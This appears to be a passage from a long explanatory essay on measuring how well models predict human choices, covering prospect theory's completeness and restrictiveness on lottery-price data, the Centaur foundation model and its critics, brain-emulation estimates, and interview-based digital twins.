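A theory that does no better than the naive rule has a completeness of 0, and one that removes all the removable error has a completeness of 1.

The Zurich data contain 8,906 prices from 179 students for the same 50 two-outcome lotteries, half over gains and half over losses. The naive rule predicts that each price will equal the lottery's average payout. The lookup table predicts the average price students named for each lottery. Fudenberg and colleagues split the data into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. They did the same for the imitation coin flips described earlier.

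The theory tested on the coin flips comes from the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos. In it, each past head makes another head less likely, and older heads usually have a smaller effect.

| Average squared error | Lottery prices | Eighth coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 103.81 | 0.2500 |
| Theory | 68.43 | 0.2492 |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 0.2441 |
| Completeness of the theory | 92% | 14% |

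Prospect theory's squared error of 68.43 means that its predicted price typically differs from a student's actual price by about 8.3, in the units of the prizes. The lookup table's predictions are off by 8.1, so no formula that uses only the prizes and the probability could do much better. The difference of 2.85 between the two squared errors is roughly the average squared gap between the theory's price for a lottery and the students' true average price, by the identity that Lundberg and colleagues use. The theory's price is therefore typically about 1.7 away from the true average, compared with about 6.2 for the naive rule.

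For the coin flips, by contrast, Rabin and Vayanos's theory captures only a seventh of the lookup table's improvement on guessing, which is itself small. Much cruder rules do better. A table with eight rows, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven flips, is 59 percent complete. Another eight-row table that uses only the last three flips is 36 percent complete. People do tend to avoid repeating themselves, as the theory supposes, but their strings also contain regularities that it misses.

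### What 92 percent does not mean

A score of 92 percent does not make prospect theory well-specified, because the formula predicts only an average price, not the spread of prices around it. The theory is probably not exactly right about the averages either. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, repeated the exercise with only the 25 lotteries over gains and found a completeness of 95 percent with a standard error of 2 points, more than two standard errors short of 100.

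The score also depends on the features, because recording more of them can lower the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their prices for five lotteries, then predicted their prices for the other 45. Grouping the students lowered the irreducible error from 65.58 to 55.45, so part of what had looked like noise was stable differences between people. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, was 96 percent complete against this new benchmark. The benchmark took the three groups as given, so this result does not show how much a finer sorting would help.

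A model's completeness also depends on the test questions. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a theory of how people play a simple game for the first time, which assumes that some players act at random and others reason one or more steps ahead of them. The theory was 97 percent complete for games in which one action had by far the best average payoff, but 68 percent complete for games in which no action was always worse than another. They also note that other researchers got a similarly good result for prospect theory with some three-outcome lotteries, but that experiments by Bernheim and Sprenger show that result cannot hold for all of them.

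Experimenters can also look for the questions that a theory gets wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes an algorithm by Mullainathan and Rambachan that searches for sets of lotteries on which expected utility fails. The algorithm found the pattern with the $3,000 and $4,000 prizes and some previously undocumented failures. The researchers confirmed in experiments that people violate the theory on the lotteries it generated. A theory that does well on a random sample of lotteries can still do badly on ones an algorithm picks out.

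Finally, the 92 percent is for predicting prices under squared error, where the best prediction is the average price. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a model may predict very well how much a price cut will increase total sales and still be unable to predict which customers will buy more. The choice of what to predict can matter a lot. The game theory model above was only 44 percent complete when Fudenberg, Gao and Liang used it to predict the full distribution of actions instead of the single action a player would take, although they also used a different selection of games.

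### Would the formula have fitted anything?

A flexible enough formula can fit almost any data, so a good fit is not always evidence for a theory. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore test how well prospect theory fits random data. They generate 1,000 sets of random average prices for the 25 lotteries over gains. Each price has to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or better odds has to have a higher price. For each set, they find the parameters that bring prospect theory closest to the prices. The theory's restrictiveness is its average squared distance from the random prices, divided by the same distance for the naive rule. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit any prices that meet these two conditions, and a score of 1 means that it fits the random prices no better than the naive rule.

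Prospect theory with three free parameters has a restrictiveness of 0.28, which means it removes 72 percent of the naive rule's distance on invented prices, compared with 95 percent on the real ones. It fits the real prices better, but it would have had most of its success with almost any sensible set of prices for these lotteries. A rival theory, in which people particularly dislike outcomes below the lottery's price, did worse. Its restrictiveness is 0.47 and its completeness is 27 percent, so it fits the real prices less well than it fits the average set of invented ones.

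Prospect theory is more restrictive for more complicated lotteries, because the same few parameters have to account for more kinds of price. Its restrictiveness score is 0.57 for a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 for a set of six-outcome lotteries. A completeness of 95 percent on six-outcome lotteries would be much better evidence for the theory than the same figure on two-outcome lotteries.

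Fudenberg, Gao and Liang find that letting γ vary improves the fit to the real prices a lot and makes the theory only a little more flexible. Letting δ vary hardly improves the fit but makes the theory much more flexible. A version with only γ free is both more complete and more restrictive than one with α and δ free. This is some evidence that people treat small and large probabilities differently, at least in this task.

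### Letting a neural network draw the curves

Fifty lotteries are a tiny fraction of those an experimenter could offer, so psychologists have used many more. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), fairly generic machine-learning models beat psychologists' theories in a competition to predict choices between gambles, even though they had only 210 pairs to learn from. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues then collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs for *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), using online workers who received a tenth of their winnings from one randomly selected pair.

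That is about 19 judgments per pair, so even if they were independent, a lookup table's estimates would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With data like these, researchers have to use a flexible algorithm as the benchmark instead, and it may fall short of the best possible prediction.

Peterson and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to study this kind of choice. As Liang describes the work, they kept the structure of the classical theories but let a network learn the functions inside them. In the neural version of expected utility, the network could learn any utility function, and in the neural version of prospect theory, it could also learn any weighting function. Neural prospect theory predicted new choices slightly more accurately than neural expected utility, and it also outperformed prospect theory with the usual weighting formulas.

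The usual formulas for w(p) therefore miss something about how people respond to probabilities, which makes them misspecified for these choices. But the advantage over neural expected utility was small, so probability weights explained little more once the utility function was flexible enough. γ made a much bigger difference in the Zurich comparison, but the two results do not conflict, because that comparison restricted utility to a power function and used prices for a few lotteries instead of choices between many.

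Neither version closes the whole gap. Liang, citing Peterson and colleagues, lists choices between pairs of lotteries among the problems where existing economic models predict far less well than machine learning. One possible reason is that the value people place on a lottery depends on context. Both neural versions give each lottery a value that does not depend on what else is on offer. A network that receives both lotteries at once can let the value of one depend on the other, which is impossible under any choice of v and w.

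Liang's review reports mixed results for other tasks. Economic models come close to machine learning in predicting prices for lotteries with two or three outcomes, choices between risky options with two or three equally likely states, and average cooperation in a repeated game. They do much worse than machine learning for lotteries with unknown probabilities. Liang considers it an open question whether anyone can tell in advance on which tasks economic models will come close to machine learning.

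### Taking a fitted model to new lotteries

Completeness measures performance on the same kind of data that the model was fitted to. Steinhardt's counterfactual standard requires more, and *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a test that is closer to it. The test used prices for two-outcome lotteries from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. It compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible algorithms, including a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into sets and predicts a single price for each set.

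When Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues trained and tested the models within one group, the flexible algorithms did slightly better. Both algorithms beat the two economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, although prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times that of the random forest. Prospect theory did better when they trained on one group and tested on another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the test group. Across pairs of groups, the 5th percentile of this ratio was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but the 95th percentile was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

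The flexible algorithms did badly mainly when the new group had priced different lotteries. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that used almost the same lotteries in 30 countries, and among those groups the algorithms transferred about as well as the economic theories. The data therefore do not support overfitting to the quirks of one group of people as the full explanation for their failures.

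Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues explain the reason with an example. Suppose the only training data are prices of $3 for a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal probability. A decision tree predicts $3, and expected utility can also fit this price exactly. The next lottery pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise, and people price it at $11. The fitted utility function gives a price just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, less than the smallest prize, because it hasn't learned how one lottery relates to another.

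A misspecified formula can therefore be more useful than a flexible algorithm that fits the original data better. Liang reports that other researchers found something similar for cash transfer programmes, where models with economic structure gave better policy advice in new contexts than flexible algorithms did, but thinks more evidence is needed to know how general the pattern is. The advantage narrowed when Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues trained on three groups at a time instead of one. An error 2.6 times the best achievable is also still large, so prospect theory with parameters from one experiment can predict badly in the next.

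### Do people keep the same curvature and weights?

Predicting the average price of a two-outcome lottery is about as favourable a case as the study of preferences offers, and a formula with four parameters comes close to the best possible prediction. The average price has a true value that doesn't depend on the formula, because it is the average of the prices everyone in the group would give. But people usually estimate α to learn about attitudes to risk, and what α measures, like the kiosk owner's utilities, depends on the rest of the formula.

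Suppose one person has the Zurich values, with α = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, and another has α = 1, so that every dollar adds the same utility, with δ = 0.63 and γ = 0.54. For any chance between 5 and 95 percent of winning $100 and otherwise nothing, they would name prices within a dollar of each other. An economist who saw only such prices, with a little noise, could not tell whether these people value extra dollars less and less or are merely pessimistic about their chances. Lotteries with two positive prizes can tell them apart. For an even chance of $100 or $50, the first would name $73 and the second $69. But telling them apart this way relies on the power function and the weighting formula both being right, and Peterson and colleagues' results suggest that the usual weighting formulas are not.

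The weights also seem to change with the task. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) summarises a well-known finding that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the odds, and too little when they learn the odds by experience. The error changes direction between tasks, whereas gravity varies by only half of one percent over the Earth's surface.

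The usual formula for w(p) cannot easily fit such a reversal. If γ is below 1, then for any δ above zero the formula gives sufficiently rare events more weight than their probability. Both Fudenberg, Gao and Liang and the transfer study restrict γ to values between 0 and 1, as is customary. Within that range, the formula underweights very rare events only if γ is exactly 1 and δ is below 1, and it then underweights common events as well. Allowing γ above 1 would help, but described and experienced odds would then need different values of γ. If the two kinds of task were pooled, the best-fitting γ would depend on how many of each the data contained, just as the umbrella estimate depended on the mix of forecasts.

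So a fitted γ is useful for predicting how similar people will price similar lotteries that are described to them, but it does not capture how those people treat probabilities in every setting. All 44 groups in the transfer study named prices, so the study does not show whether parameters fitted to prices would predict which lottery people choose. This is a large gap, because people sometimes put a higher price on one bet and then choose the other.

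## Centaur: one model for 160 psychology experiments

Prospect theory predicts how people price gambles, but not how they learn, plan or remember. Psychologists have separate models for those tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to cover all these tasks with a single model, Centaur.

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained to predict text. Its developers wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English. For a slot-machine task, the text gives the instructions and then lists, in order, each machine the participant chose and how many points it awarded. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

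Binz and colleagues turned Llama into Centaur by adding new parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, and training only these to predict the next choice in each transcript. They ignored errors in predicting the surrounding text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

### A score with an unknown floor

Binz and colleagues score a model by its average negative log-likelihood over all choices. For each choice, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 scores 1.61. Guessing, which gives each of two options a probability of 0.5, scores 0.69.

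Even a perfect model cannot usually score zero. For the person who drinks tea on seven mornings out of ten, the well-specified model scores 0.61. A model that gives tea a probability of 0.9 scores 0.76, which is worse than guessing, because it is so badly wrong on the coffee mornings. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + D(p\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

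The first term on the right is the irreducible error for this score, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two models predict the same choices from the same record, the irreducible error is the same for both, so the difference between their scores shows which is closer to the true process, but not how close either is.

### New people, new stories, new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They compared it with plain Llama and, where they could, with a model that psychologists had designed for the task.

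| Average score (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the tasks have different numbers of options. In the first row, the scores mean that Centaur typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better than those models in all but one experiment.

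The task with a new story is the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks one of two aliens for treasure. The new version has magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the third row, the psychologists' model did little better than guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. Its parameters came from a similar task with two options and transferred badly. Binz and colleagues had no psychologists' model for logical reasoning, because no experiment in Psych-101 was similar enough to fit one to. They also tried six more kinds of experiment. Centaur clearly beat Llama in five, and the difference in the sixth could have been chance.

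The comparison with the psychologists' models is a little uneven. Binz and colleagues fitted each of those models with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes everything a participant has done so far in the session, so it can adjust its predictions to a cautious person or an impatient one. Some of its lead may come from this adjustment rather than from a better account of the task.

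The paper's only estimates of irreducible error support this. Binz and colleagues made them for just two experiments, because the calculation is difficult when each answer depends on earlier ones, as in most of the others. One experiment was the large set of choices between gambles that Peterson and colleagues had used for their neural networks. The other asked people to choose between money now and more money later. In both, Centaur did substantially better than the supposed limit, because Binz and colleagues had calculated the limit as if each answer depended only on the question, while Centaur also used the person's earlier answers. When they made it predict each answer separately, Centaur did only about as well as the psychologists' models and reached roughly half of the estimated limit on performance. So Centaur's better performance than other models does not show that it is close to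 the true process, and for the other experiments nobody has directly estimated how much its predictions could still improve.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 to see whether size matters. It hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when the part added to it had enough adjustable parameters. That model has fewer than one parameter for every hundred neurons in a human brain, so it is far smaller than a neuron-by-neuron model would be.

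More data didn't help much either. With each doubling of the training data, the score of Oh and Gobet's largest model improved by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The models behave as if they were near a floor, but Oh and Gobet warn that the floor may come from the training method, which could be unable to extract some patterns in the data.

Scores on eighteen new experiments showed no sign of a floor. The eight most comparable models scored between 0.79 and 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on Psych-101, and the larger models did better. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model not trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using models trained in this way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but only in the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

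### Using Centaur to repair a simple model

An estimate like this can help researchers even if they don't know how the predictor works. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts, who are 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent reliable, rate each product as good or bad. The original study had considered three strategies: add up the good ratings weighted by reliability, count the good ratings, or follow the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently.

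Binz and colleagues gave transcripts of the experiment to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its proposals was that people count good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. They turned this into a formula and compared it with the other strategies by the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

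where L is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices and k is the number of parameters fitted to them. Lower is better, and each extra parameter costs two points. DeepSeek-R1's strategy beat the three original ones with an AIC of 181.7, but Centaur's was 72.5. People's choices were therefore much more predictable than the best simple strategy implied.

Next, Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all ten, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. In a typical case, the 90 and 60 percent experts rated product A as good, the 60 percent expert and the other two rated product B as good, and the participant chose A. DeepSeek-R1's strategy predicts B because it has three good ratings and A has two.

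They replaced the strict order of the two rules with an average of them. The new score for a product is

$$\sigma \times (\text{expert-weighted sum}) + (1-\sigma) \times (\text{number of good ratings}),$$

where the expert-weighted sum gives the four experts weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. For A and B, these sums are 1.125 and 0.875. If σ is 0.9, A scores 1.21 and B scores 1.09, so the formula favours A. The AIC of this model was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and anyone can read how it works.

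Researchers had used this method before, but needed a very large data set for each task. Oh and Gobet describe a study that used 82.8 million moves in a board game to find faults in a model of planning. The product experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a good predictor from scratch. Centaur could still serve as the benchmark because it had already learned enough from other people and tasks.

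However, comparing a simple model with Centaur will not reveal a pattern that both miss, so an AIC of 71.7 does not show that the simple model has reached the limit.

The choices also leave the strategy itself uncertain. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb and do not weigh up the experts' ratings. But the combination is an average of two weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. With σ at 0.9, the formula gives the experts weights of about 1.00, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Someone who used neither rule and simply weighed the ratings this way would make every choice with the same probability as someone who combined the rules, so more choices between products could not distinguish the two strategies. The original weighing strategy did badly because its weights were fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

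### Taking the instructions away

Centaur might predict well by learning that people tend to repeat or alternate their answers, without using any information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) raised this possibility, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best.

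Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial, in another they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, and in the third they deleted everything except the participant's choices. Centaur did worse on all three versions than on the original text. It still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two tasks when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

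The false order is a weaker test than it looks, because the transcripts still came from people who had never seen that order and had pressed other keys as well. Anyone predicting such a person's next key should give more weight to the person's earlier choices than to an order they are plainly ignoring. A more informative test would put the order at the start of an empty session and check whether Centaur predicts J from the first trial, since most people would presumably press it.

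The test without instructions matters more for counterfactual questions. After a few trials, the choices and payoffs may reveal so much about a task that the instructions add little. But researchers often want to know what people would do if they were told something different, and a model that hardly uses instructions is unlikely to predict that correctly.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of these tests on 27 experiments, using eight of their own models instead of Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after each change to the text, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Without the instructions, the figure was 0.84. When they also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", it fell to −0.12. When the text contained little more than the choices, it was −0.26. On average, past choices alone were not enough to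 beat guessing, although they did account for much of the advantage in two tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined.

Scores below 0 suggest that the unfamiliar wording also misled the models, since a model that merely lacked information could guess and score 0. The tests therefore probably exaggerate how much the models depend on the missing details. A second test avoids this problem by changing only the order of past trials. Shuffling the trials barely changed the predictions when people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, a task where the order carried no information, but it did change them when each offer depended on the previous answer.

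Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before the article was published. Some of them have since tested Centaur again in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which assembled Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people. On tasks Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people's responses better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is hard to explain if Centaur only memorised quirks of its training tasks, but it does not show which information Centaur uses.

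### Predicting without explaining

*Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource, but argues that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests and that the model lacks the basic limits of a human mind. The paper adds that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists nothing, because predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it.

Centaur lacks some of the limits that people have. In a news report quoted by ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers says that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people can usually remember about seven. A language model has the whole list of digits in its input and can copy it. Bowers and his colleagues could also prompt Centaur to give reaction times of one millisecond. Like the straight line fitted to a curve, Centaur can fail badly outside the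 range of its training data.

People generally take longer over choices when they are less certain. Binz and colleagues reported that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions, together with differences between people and tasks, accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 percent for the psychologists' models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that this is not separate evidence, because the uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur gives to the choices. A model that predicts choices better should also predict response times better, even if nothing in it resembles the time a person takes to think.

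Da Pelo and colleagues also try to show that systems that nobody claims resemble a human mind can do as well as Centaur. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the rewards in the two-step task, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51. But when they withheld the reward on the current trial, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. Participants learn that reward only after choosing, so the earlier scores are weak evidence that such systems can match Centaur.

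Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a better argument in *Not Even Wrong*. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that the method behind Centaur could fit such data just as well, if people behaved that way. The concern about prospect theory and invented prices was the same, but Centaur is a far more flexible model.

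Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur is specific to humans. In a study where participants predicted how others would play simple economic games, Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about human players but only 35 percent about artificial ones, and people had shown a similar difference. However, Centaur had already been trained on human data, so this result doesn't address Orr and colleagues' concern about what the same network could have learned from other data.

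Some uses of a model don't require an explanation. Musslick (2025) points to AlphaFold, which accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and sees no reason why a simulator of human behaviour would need to model mechanisms either. But Musslick objects that Centaur is not yet a reliable simulator, which would have to reproduce known effects across many tasks and also work beyond known experiments. This is the right standard for someone who wants to try out an experiment cheaply before recruiting participants.

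### From choices to preferences

Centaur's results show that the psychologists' models are misspecified. Apart from sampling noise, Centaur's score cannot be below the irreducible error. The psychologists' models scored about 0.13 worse on average over nearly a million choices, so at least that much of their error was avoidable with the same record. There is no such minimum for Centaur's own avoidable error until somebody builds a better predictor, but its digit recall shows that it is wrong in at least some situations outside its training data.

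Centaur is much less useful for finding out what people want. It estimates the chance that a person will choose a particular gamble, but none of its parameters represents a liking for risk or a dislike of waiting. A researcher could run Centaur on thousands of gambles and fit prospect theory to its predictions, but the resulting α would be no easier to interpret than one fitted to people's choices. Even if all its probabilities were exactly right, Centaur would reveal no more about preferences than the lookup table does.

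Newer models learn from more kinds of data about people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, which is trained on personality questionnaires, attitude surveys and everyday choices as well as experiments. Psych-101 does not link the same person's data across experiments, so researchers cannot use it to test whether somebody who avoids risky gambles is also cautious in other tasks, as one would expect if caution were a stable preference rather than a response to one kind of question. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a participant will behave in one experiment from a transcript of the same participant in another.

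## Simulating a single person

The reader who asked about well-specified models guessed that predicting one person perfectly would require modelling every neuron, and that no realistic AI could store such a model. Centaur and the psychologists' models predict what people do in an hour or so of a laboratory task. A model of a single person would have to assign the right probabilities to whatever that person does at work, at home and in the voting booth. Copying the brain is the most literal way to attempt this.

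### Would a brain fit in a computer?

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

To store a synapse, a computer has to record which neuron it leads to and how strongly it acts. Thirty-seven binary digits are enough to give each of 86 billion neurons its own number. Eight bytes, or 64 digits, therefore hold that number and leave 27 digits for the strength. The whole map takes

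$$10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{synapses} \times 8\ \text{bytes} = 0.8\text{ to }8\ \text{petabytes}.$$

Zanichelli and colleagues describe petabyte storage (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) as common in small and mid-sized data centres, and the El Capitan supercomputer has 5.4 petabytes of fast working memory. Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,000 graphics processors. Their model isn't a copy of any particular person's brain, because no synapse-level map of a whole human brain exists.

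So the guess about storage is wrong if a synapse is little more than an address and a strength, but it could be right if finer detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that a brain might take anything from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, depending on how much biological detail the model needs. The low figure is about 0.6 petabytes. The high figure is nearly 90,000 times the world's total digital storage in 2025, which was 16 million petabytes by one estimate. Nobody knows which details affect behaviour, or therefore which end of the range is closer.

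### What nobody has measured

Data about real brains are much scarcer than storage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Software traced its neurons, and experts then spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the errors. They had corrected 104 cells when they released the data. At that speed, correcting the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. According to its developers, one newer program increases throughput 84-fold, but the work would still take nearly two million years.

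Researchers can also map a brain this way only after death, because they have to fix it in chemicals and slice it. Even a perfect map would therefore come too late to predict the person's behaviour. In living people, researchers have used a single probe during surgery to record about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once.

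A brain's wiring is also not enough to predict what it will do. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what they would expect from the diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one recent set of neural networks can predict the worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds.

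Synapses also change with use. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term changes out of their hardware estimates and note that a brain simulated this way could not form new memories. Such a copy would diverge from the original as soon as the original learned something.

### A fruit fly that walks

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much behaviour follows from wiring. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated fly body, which then showed several behaviours. Eon's own account, reprinted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, adds that an earlier version of the model, without a body, predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure does not measure how closely the new simulated fly matches a real one.

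Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* lists two objections, that the scan lacks critical motor neurons and that the model cannot learn. Biologists have since partly addressed the first. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of the spinal cord, for a total of about 100 million synaptic connections. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. Local circuits control much of it, so a model of the brain alone may miss part of what produces an action.

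A simulated animal's ability to walk is weak evidence that its synapses are modelled correctly, because earlier projects made virtual animals move by reinforcement learning, with no brain data. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes a network that has the fly's wiring and can start walking, go straight and turn, but every healthy fly does these things. A model of one fly would have to turn left as often as that fly does in the same situations, and still match it after the fly has learned to avoid a smell.

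### Agents built from interviews

A model can assign the right probabilities to a person's behaviour without modelling their neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably make one up.

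The best-known attempt of this kind first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In the current version, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, describe two-hour interviews that an AI interviewer conducted by voice with 1,052 American adults. The participants also filled in surveys and took part in behavioural experiments. Park and colleagues then gave a language model different information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. These are the results for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

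| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

They also trained a model on other participants' self-reports and answers to the same questions, and it reached 75.2 percent.

People's agreement with themselves is not an upper limit on a simulation's accuracy, so dividing 72.8 by 79.5 does not show that the simulation is 92 percent of the way to perfection. Suppose somebody says yes to a question with probability 0.7 each time, independently. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, while a forecaster who always predicts yes is right 70 percent of the time. If the survey had only yes-or-no questions and people answered in this way, the best achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 79.5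 to 88.4 percent when average agreement was 79.5 percent.

The extra information improved predictions of personality traits, but not of economic choices with real money at stake. In economic games, the simulated people were also more rational than the real ones, and neither interviews nor further training reduced this error. This is a serious weakness for studying preferences, because real money gives people a reason to choose what they actually want.

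### Later tests

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a public data set for building similar simulations, or "digital twins", of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins' accuracy on new questions was 87 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article.

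The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means every answer matches exactly and near misses get partial credit. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a language model given no information about the person scored 0.734. High scores are easy to get on this scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along it, somebody who always chose the midpoint would score 0.75.

Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. Park and colleagues had earlier reported much higher correlations, but they calculated these across questions within each person. If nearly everyone in a survey rates kindness at 6 or 7 and theft at 1 or 2, a simulation that gives every person 6.5 and 1.5 would correlate almost perfectly with each of them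 across the questions, even though it contained no information about how they differ.

The two teams also disagree about how much a detailed record adds. It raised accuracy over demographic details by up to 12 points for Park and colleagues, but by almost nothing for Peng and colleagues. The test questions may explain the gap. Peng and colleagues used new material on many topics, and they point out that nobody outside the earlier project can check how closely its interviews overlapped with its test questions. Different scoring may also account for some of the gap. The format of the record is unlikely to be the reason, because Park and colleagues did about as well with surveys as with interviews.

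Richer records do seem to help simulations capture differences between people. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares simulations of people's attitudes to retirement. Those based on seven demographic facts per person bunched around the average and missed how three psychological factors combine to affect saving, one of the original study's main findings. Those based on about 175 answers per person picked up some effects of this kind, but often got their size or direction wrong.

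### Six outcomes and 160 teams

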